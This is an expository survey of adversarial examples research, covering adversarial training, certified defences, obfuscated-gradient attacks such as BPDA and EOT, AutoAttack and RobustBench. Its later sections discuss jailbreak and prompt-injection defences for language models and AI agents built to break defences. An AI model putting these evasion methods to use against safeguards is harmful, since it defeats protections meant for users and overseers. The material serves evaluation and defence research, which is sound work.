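Ensemble adversarial training took some of its adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stayed fixed, so that training could not weaken those examples. For one large ImageNet network, this cut the worst error under transferred attacks to 27.0%, from 34.5% with one-step adversarial training and 44.4% without adversarial training. The network won the first round of a 2017 defence competition, in which the attackers had no access to it. White-box attackers, who had full access to the network, still did about as well as before when they used iterative or random-step attacks.

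### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted and worked back to a training method. They looked for the weights θ that solve:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst loss low on average. If the worst loss for a picture is low enough, no allowed perturbation can change its label. One-step training uses the same formula but solves the inner part badly.

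For the inner part they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the basic iterative method started from a random point within ε of the picture. On CIFAR-10, ε was 8 and each step moved a pixel by 2. A pixel originally at 100 might start at 105, move to 107 and then to 109, and be put back to the limit of 108. After seven steps, the training program uses the finished picture, with its correct label, for an ordinary weight update. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one for this update. The theorem's assumptions don't quite hold here, since ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

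The defence depends on whether PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation. The loss has many local maxima, so a higher one could exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the same region, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

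The next table compares training methods on CIFAR-10. The wide network has ten times as many filters as the narrow one in most of its layers.

| Network and training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |
| Narrow, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

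The second row shows both label leaking and gradient masking. Anyone who tested that network only with FGSM would have found it more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and wrongly judged it robust.

Mądry and colleagues stressed the importance of network size, because a boundary that keeps a whole box of pictures on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates single pictures. Their smallest MNIST networks could be trained to classify ordinary digits but, when trained against PGD, gave the same answer for every picture. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, where widening the network raised ordinary accuracy by eight points but robust accuracy by only two.

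### The MNIST result and the public challenge

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Part of this success comes from the dataset, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and rounding each to the nearer one removes most of a 0.3 change. The network learned a version of this rounding in training. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer had any effect, and each compared a pixel with a threshold.

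The two papers differ on how much this explains. Tramèr and colleagues report that rounding the pixels makes networks similarly robust without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues built the tricks they had observed into networks by hand, and PGD fooled those networks on every test picture. Either way, the protection was narrow, since accuracy dropped sharply for pixel changes just beyond 0.3.

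They published their code and invited other researchers to attack both networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, still listed the 2017 CIFAR-10 model in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. After nearly nine years of better attacks, that was less than two points below the original 45.8%. This strongly supports the conjecture about PGD, at least for networks trained this way.

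### Proof by checking every case

However many attacks fail, the next one might succeed. A proof removes that doubt, and the first methods tried to produce exact proofs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used the fact that a ReLU network is linear once we know which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero. For each combination, a standard algorithm called the simplex method can decide whether any input in a given region produces a wrong answer. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

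Reluplex avoids most case splits. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when the same ReLU has needed five corrections. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

The 45 test networks were a prototype for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs and just five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The program also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace.

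Reluplex checked one network for adversarial examples around five inputs. For two of them, it found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025. For the other three, it proved that none existed within 0.1, but the slowest of these proofs took 14,560 seconds (about four hours).

Checking a single input took four hours on a tiny network that takes only five numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their program also used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed. Researchers are still extending the approach, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks.

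### Proof by overestimating the attacker

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) gave up exactness for speed. They considered all the logits that an attacker could produce within the budget. This set has a complicated shape, so they enclosed it in a larger, simpler one. If nothing in the larger set changes the label, no attack within the budget can change it.

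The enlargement happens at each ReLU. Suppose the input to a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The true output for an input of 0 is 0, but the method allows anything from 0 to 0.5, the height at that point of a straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). With this change, finding the attacker's best result becomes a linear program. Solving one for every picture would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use a related problem, the dual. Any solution to the dual gives a safe bound. A single modified backward pass through the network computes such a bound, and training can then improve it directly.

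Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel (an L-infinity limit). It misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits and 4.11% of digits altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), and they proved that no attack within the limit could raise the error above 5.82%. The true worst-case error therefore lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. The method gave no useful guarantee for a network trained in the ordinary way, for which the bound was 100%.

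The budget was a third of the one Mądry and colleagues used. Training took about five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The bounds were looser on photographs of house numbers, where the method guaranteed an error of at most about 41% for a budget of only 0.01. Wong and Kolter called their method completely infeasible for ImageNet, because it needs a separate pass for each input value.

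A provably robust network from 2020, listed on RobustBench, gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost at 8/255, the perturbation limit now usual for CIFAR-10. It classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and its measured accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is nearly exact.

### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing reached ImageNet by ignoring the inside of the network. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Noise of standard deviation σ hides small deliberate changes, since the noisy copies of a picture and of its slightly altered version overlap almost completely. Earlier researchers had already derived guarantees for this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved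 the best possible one. The answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 size below:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

p_A is the probability of the most common label under noise, p_B is the probability of the second most common, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "pig" and the other 10% "dog", then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. With a 99% to 1% split, R is 0.58.

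The proof is based on the classifier with these probabilities that would be easiest to fool. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and even its answer stays the same up to the distance R. The argument needs no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
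| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls. The radii are also small. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph, moves each value by a third of one colour level, whereas the usual L-infinity budget lets an attacker move every value by four levels.

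The defender can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability, not with certainty. Each answer also requires running the network on many noisy copies of the input, although it can process them in parallel.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Ordered by publication date, the best L-infinity score rose from 44% for the 2017 model to 60% in 2019, 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023. The top entry in April 2026 was a network from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% on ordinary pictures. Bunzel, surveying the same leaderboard in July 2026, counted 98 models for this budget and none newer than 2024. (Bunzel names another network, with 75.28%, as the most robust, but RobustBench lists a stronger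 attack that lowers it to 73.10%.)

The most robust networks still use adversarial training, but with far more data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading one on 300 million synthetic pictures (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training.

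They also asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on how realistic the pictures are. Even with perfect synthetic pictures, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The study's best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations.

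People also seem to score about 90% on attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and some no longer looked like their original label. The researchers estimate that this is true of about one attacked picture in ten, because fooling a robust network sometimes requires changing what people see in the picture. Sharif and colleagues had found in 2018 that changes within a norm limit could mislead people, but their limit was three times as loose. The new result suggests that the usual limit of 8/255 is already too loose for some CIFAR-10 pictures, and that a network could get a perfect score only by agreeing with labels that people reject.

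The human study was small, and the prediction extends the curve by a factor of about a billion in computation. It also assumes today's training methods and one family of networks. The prediction is a good reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the problem, but it is much weaker evidence about what a better method could do.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report ordinary accuracy without giving the accuracy an undefended network would reach. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives averages, with losses in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

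| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column better measures how much accuracy adversarial training itself loses, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs or extra training data. The measure is approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture rather than an identical one. The most robust networks also lose less accuracy than the average. On CIFAR-10, the ten networks most robust to L-infinity attacks trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points.

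Whether a robust network is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If every error matters equally, the leading robust network is better than an ordinary one with 94.78% accuracy once attackers alter more than about 1.5% of the inputs. Against the best ordinary model, which is 99.5% accurate, the threshold is about 7%. Both thresholds are based on the assumption that attacks on the ordinary model always succeed. A photo-sorting program is unlikely to face so many attacks, but a content filter might.

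### What does a certificate secure?

A different problem once a system is in use is that certificates don't show whether its answers are right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate concerns the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. A classifier that gives every input the same answer would therefore receive a certificate for every input, and an adversarial example can receive one if it lies deep enough inside the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot reveal whether someone has already altered the input. They add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search for adversarial examples.

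Wong and Kolter had seemed to prove the opposite. If a picture has a certificate for a budget ε, every picture within ε of it gets the same label. That includes the original an attacker may have started from, so an attacker who stayed within ε cannot have changed the label. A system that rejects pictures without a certificate will therefore catch every successful attack of that size, but it will also reject some pictures that nobody has altered.

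The two positions are compatible, because the proof assumes an attacker who stays within the budget, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for such an attacker. They warn about users who hear "guaranteed" and forget the condition. Wong and Kolter stated the condition clearly, and gave Sharif and colleagues' printed glasses as an example of an attack that no L-infinity budget covers.

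## How did the broken defences change the way robustness is tested?

By 2018 testing a defence against iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) was standard, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. Many of these defences had only made the gradients useless to the attacker. Over the next few years researchers worked out warning signs, guidelines and a standard set of attacks. These made false claims of robustness much easier to catch, but they do not replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

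### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defences accepted that year by the ICLR conference. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily produces. They found three causes and developed a way to get around each.

The first cause is a step with no usable slope, which they called a shattered gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does a pixel of 0.53, so a small change has no effect and the slope is zero. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the picture through the complete defence, but leaves out the rounding when it computes the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f is the network:

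slope of f(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at g(x)

The attack computes the network's slope at the rounded value, 0.5, and applies it to the unrounded pixel. After four steps of 0.01 the pixel has reached 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the network's input changes. This works because rounding leaves the picture nearly as it was. If a defence's processing alters the picture more than that, the attacker replaces the processing with a similar but smooth function, again only when computing the gradient.

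Randomness is another cause. If a defence resizes each picture at random, for example, the gradient for one size is a poor guide to the next. The attack therefore averages the gradient over many random draws, using expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle.

Finally, some defences clean the picture in a long loop of computations. The loop behaves like a very deep network, so the gradients shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The attacker can avoid the loop with a change of variable. For example, if the loop replaces each picture with the nearest one that a generator network can produce, the attacker searches directly among the generator's outputs, which a perfect loop would leave unchanged.

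The table lists the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. The two that transform or randomly resize images were tested on ImageNet, Defense-GAN on MNIST, and the other four on CIFAR-10.

| Method | What it does | What defeated it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the picture or rebuilds it from patches of others | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
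| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Measures distances to neighbouring pictures inside the network | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the picture at random | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generator's nearest output | BPDA | 55% |

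The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack covering many more random patterns as computationally impossible. EOT cut their network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

### Seven of nine, or six?

Sources count these results differently. Athalye and colleagues excluded two ICLR defences that came with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box security. Of the nine papers that remained, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. In their conclusion they write of circumventing "seven of nine", which includes the partial break, and Zhang and colleagues also wrote in 2026 that the attacks had circumvented all seven. The designers of one of the seven, local intrinsic dimensionality, had proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples and not as a defence, though they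 had also argued that it was hard to evade.

Defense-GAN resisted attack partly because it worked imperfectly. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, at an average distance from the original images about 1.5 times that needed to fool an undefended network. A perfect version of the defence would have left these examples unchanged. The real one finds the nearest output only approximately, so it altered the examples and the attack failed. An attack using BPDA then succeeded on 45% of the images.

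The other two papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below the reported figure. One of these defences was the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

Thermometer encoding shows how a weak test can harm the defence itself. Its designers built their own attack, used it for adversarial training, and then measured 80% accuracy. Because the network had been trained against an attack that was too weak, BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

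The designers' own results contained a clue. Adversarial examples copied from another network had cut accuracy to 67%, so a black-box attack did more damage than their white-box one. That should not happen, since an attacker who knows everything about a network can also run any black-box attack on it. Athalye and colleagues listed this as a warning sign, along with four others:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
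- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures.

### A checklist with a warning attached

In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues drew on this experience to write general guidelines. The nine authors included people who had designed defences, among them Mądry and Nicolas Papernot, whose defensive distillation Carlini had broken. The main advice was that designers should try as hard as they can to break their own defence, using attacks made for it. The group rejected tests against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors, but only to show how weak some of the detectors were. They regretted not having made that purpose clear, because other researchers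 were citing the study to justify the same test.

A defence may rely on some secret information, as a cipher relies on its key, but the secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the model's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

Much of the checklist consists of simple tests of whether the attack is working. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. Some claims can't be true of any defence. The median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar picture of a different digit is below 9, so no network can require a median change of 9 or more to fool it.

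Another rule is that when several attacks are tested, a picture counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack. Suppose a model classifies ten pictures correctly, but one attack makes it misclassify pictures 1, 2 and 3, and another makes it misclassify pictures 3, 4 and 5. A paper that reports only the best single attack would give an accuracy of 70%. But an attacker can try both on every picture, so the right figure is 50%.

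The authors also asked designers of defences to release their code and trained networks. For the ICLR study, Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them.

Carlini and colleagues began their checklist by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly. They warned that a useless defence could probably satisfy every item and that some of the strongest known defences failed to do so. They also noted that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-tested earlier defences.

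### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

The advice changed how designers tested their defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then used existing techniques to attack thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of every one below what its designers had claimed. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out which attack would beat their own.

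One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the logits move. It relies on the idea that adversarial examples are less stable under noise than ordinary pictures. Its designers reported detecting 71.4% of them at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the standard attacks make unusual pictures. PGD produces examples with abnormally high confidence, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop right at the boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. So they aimed for an ordinary-looking result instead. They picked an unaltered picture x_t from another class and looked for the altered picture x′ that minimises:

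‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²

The attack alters the picture so that its logits, Z, resemble those of a genuine member of the wrong class. The detector caught only 10 to 17% of these examples, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

A second case shows that even careful designers can overestimate a defence's robustness. This defence trains a separate detector for each class against adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But one line of the attack the designers used to test it was flawed. Once the attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class could reject the picture, so much of the perturbation was wasted. An attack that targeted one class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version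 of the defence and from 55% to 37% in the other.

The second version still had 37%, so a broken defence is not always worthless. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original tests were inadequate, and they say that some of the ideas behind the defences may still improve robustness. The designers of all but one of the defences accepted that the attacks worked.

### AutoAttack

Tailored attacks take skill and time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could test robustness incorrectly. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing any settings.

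Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poorly chosen one can make a weak network look robust. The improved versions start with large steps and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best picture so far.

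One version uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), because cross-entropy fails when a network's logits are very large, as they were in defensive distillation:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label. If the correct label has a logit of 7 and the next two have 4 and 1, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the loss, since −300/600 is also −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong labels in turn.

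The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, so masked gradients don't affect it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding those with random components. For all but one, the accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The table shows the accuracy each attack left for that network and three others, all on CIFAR-10.

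| Network | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exception | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Largest fall of the 49 on CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| A network left with no robustness | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

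In the third row, a researcher who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have measured 89.5% on a network that another attack fooled on every picture. In the last row, the black-box attack beat all three gradient-based attacks, which is one of the warning signs from 2018.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) launched a leaderboard with AutoAttack as its standard test. The organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on figures from the defences' designers.

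To keep the test reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that use randomness, and networks that run an optimisation loop on each picture. These categories are close to the three sources of obfuscated gradients identified in 2018. They argue that such defences usually make attacks harder to run without adding much robustness, but accept that the rule may bias the leaderboard. For instance, it excludes randomised smoothing, which depends on random noise but comes with a proof of robustness. The leaderboard therefore records progress on one family of defences. Even so, Bunzel calls it the most widely used standard benchmark of robustness.

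### What a fixed test misses

The k-winners-take-all defence shows the limits of a fixed test particularly well, because several groups attacked it. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. By design, a tiny change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the network's answer changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is uninformative.

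AutoAttack cut the defence's reported accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope around each picture from 20,000 randomly altered copies. Their attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence to 0.16%, compared with the 50% its designers had claimed.

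The fixed test took almost no effort to run and showed that the claim was badly inflated, but the accuracy it measured was still more than a hundred times what a tailored attack left. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack brings the accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached.

Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. One easy way is to round an undefended network's logits very finely. Simple gradient attacks then fail because every gradient is zero, but an attacker who estimates the gradient with queries still succeeds. A public test is especially vulnerable to this problem because designers can keep adjusting a defence until it passes. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject pictures. It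 had covered four of the thirteen defences, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and the evidence strongly supports that use. They never claimed that a good score proves that a network is robust, and the evidence doesn't support that conclusion, especially for a network with an unusual design.

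### Can a program design the attack?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but researchers have since tried to automate at least part of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a program assembles from similar components. Such a program chooses among known attacks, so a person still has to read the paper describing a defence and work out where the defence is weak.

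Language models can at least attempt that. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a description of a defence and its code, and asked for adversarial pictures that beat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research papers and 24 from a Google self-study course. The course implementations contain similar ideas, but their code is written to be easy to analyse.

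| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the exercises (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 75% | 13% |
| Best on the real defences | 54% | 21% |

The gap suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Some of the real defences already had published attacks, but giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. The results date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. They also don't prove that each broken defence is worthless, because the researchers may have run some of them with poor settings.

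Building the benchmark showed that the 2019 advice on releasing code had only partly worked. The researchers found 211 suitable and sufficiently different defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

### Did the lessons carry over to language models?

Researchers learned from the broken defences how to expose a weak defence for image recognition, but they still cannot reliably build strong ones. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues described the field as a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new defence, and judged that no existing defence combines proof, practical robustness and the ability to work at scale.

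Some defences for language models are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developers have forbidden. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences of both kinds.

Rando and colleagues argue that testing such defences properly is harder than it was for images. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the perturbation is within the budget, and a program can check both. Harmfulness has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. That judge can be wrong, and attackers may be able to fool it. If the defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers,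 and the defence will look nearly perfect.

Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on how much the attacker may change. A norm limit made sense for pictures because turning a cat into a dog is not an interesting attack. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, so any text is allowed, and if the model's weights are public, the attacker may retrain it too. It is also harder to measure how much usefulness a defence sacrifices. Image researchers can report accuracy on ordinary pictures, but a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single score measures how useful a defended chatbot remains. Companies also change their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

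These difficulties affect some problems more than others. Rando and colleagues list seven kinds and find almost all of them in jailbreaks, but only three in membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The difficulties also don't explain every poor test. Designers of defences for language models can still attack the complete defence, try different methods and give the attacker more time, which covers most of the 2019 guidelines.

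The search for attacks is the hardest of the old methods to transfer. Gradients work well on pixels because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text changes by a word or part of a word at a time. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks by hand than automated methods did. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. Better search would help with the part of the problem that resembles image research, but researchers would still need to agree on what counts as a harmful answer. Without that agreement, two teams could run the same attack on the same model and report different success rates.

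## How did conferences and incentives shape the field?

Most of the defences that later attacks broke had passed peer review at leading conferences, so what reviewers looked for must partly explain these failures. The field developed between computer security, where conferences roughly speaking rewarded breaking systems, and machine learning, where they rewarded better scores on a shared test. Preprints, free attack software and a public competition then let both communities work on the same problem very quickly.

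### Two kinds of conference

Computer scientists publish most of their important results at conferences. The four leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS. Workshops such as AISec and WOOT (the Workshop on Offensive Technologies) take smaller papers. The main machine-learning conferences are ICLR, ICML and NIPS (called NeurIPS since 2018), and CVPR is the largest for computer vision.

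Security researchers expect an opponent who adapts. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with image spam. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside attached pictures, where text filters couldn't read them. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam pictures and software that reads text in images. Spammers then added noise to the pictures, and filter makers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Biggio and Roli want designers to simulate such attacks before releasing a system, and on that view a good attack is a contribution in itself.

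Machine-learning researchers mostly compete on a fixed test set. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial evaluation differs by one line of code. The standard program trains a model, measures its accuracy on the test pictures and reports a new record if the accuracy is high enough. The adversarial version instead measures accuracy on A(x_test, model), where A is an attack on that model.

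The same slides, with credit to the security researcher David Evans, compare what three fields count as broken. Cryptographers aim to limit an attack's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸, and call a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. For computer systems the two figures are 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. For machine learning they are 2⁻¹ (half of all attempts) and 2⁰ (every attempt).

The table places the main papers by the year of the conference, which is often the year after the preprint.

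| Year | Security venues | Machine-learning and vision venues |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | NDSS: Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector | ECML PKDD: Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack |
| 2014 | IEEE S&P: *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* | ICLR: *Intriguing properties of neural networks* |
| 2015 | WOOT: *Cocaine Noodles* | ICLR: fast gradient sign method. CVPR: fooling images |
| 2016 | IEEE S&P: defensive distillation. EuroS&P: saliency map attack. USENIX Security: *Hidden Voice Commands*, model stealing. CCS: printed glasses | CVPR: *DeepFool* |
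| 2017 | IEEE S&P: Carlini and Wagner's attack. AsiaCCS: substitute models. CCS: *MagNet*, *DolphinAttack*. AISec: ten broken detectors, *ZOO*. WOOT: combined weak defences | ICLR: adversarial training on ImageNet, transfer on ImageNet, printed photographs (workshop). CVPR: universal perturbations. NIPS: *Houdini* |
| 2018 (preprints from 2017) | | ICLR: Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training. ICML: 3D-printed turtle, Wong and Kolter's proofs. CVPR: stop-sign stickers |

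The division between machine-learning and security venues was never strict. Biggio and colleagues were security researchers, but they presented their gradient attack at a machine-learning conference, and defensive distillation appeared at IEEE S&P, a security conference. The attacks on microphones and the printed glasses mostly went to security venues, where a working demonstration against a device counts for a lot.

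Security reviewers could also reject a paper because they thought it belonged in machine learning. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, recalls that he and Wagner planned to send their attack paper to the AISec workshop because it seemed too simple for a more prestigious venue. AISec then moved its deadline, so they tried EuroS&P instead. One reviewer wrote a single sentence, saying that it was not a computer security paper and belonged at a machine-learning venue. Others found "no real insights", and the conference rejected it. IEEE S&P published it in 2017, and five years later it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a security conference. Carlini attributes its success mostly to luck, since little was known about the subject in 2016, deep learning was fashionable, and he had spent the first half of his doctorate learning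 to write attack papers.

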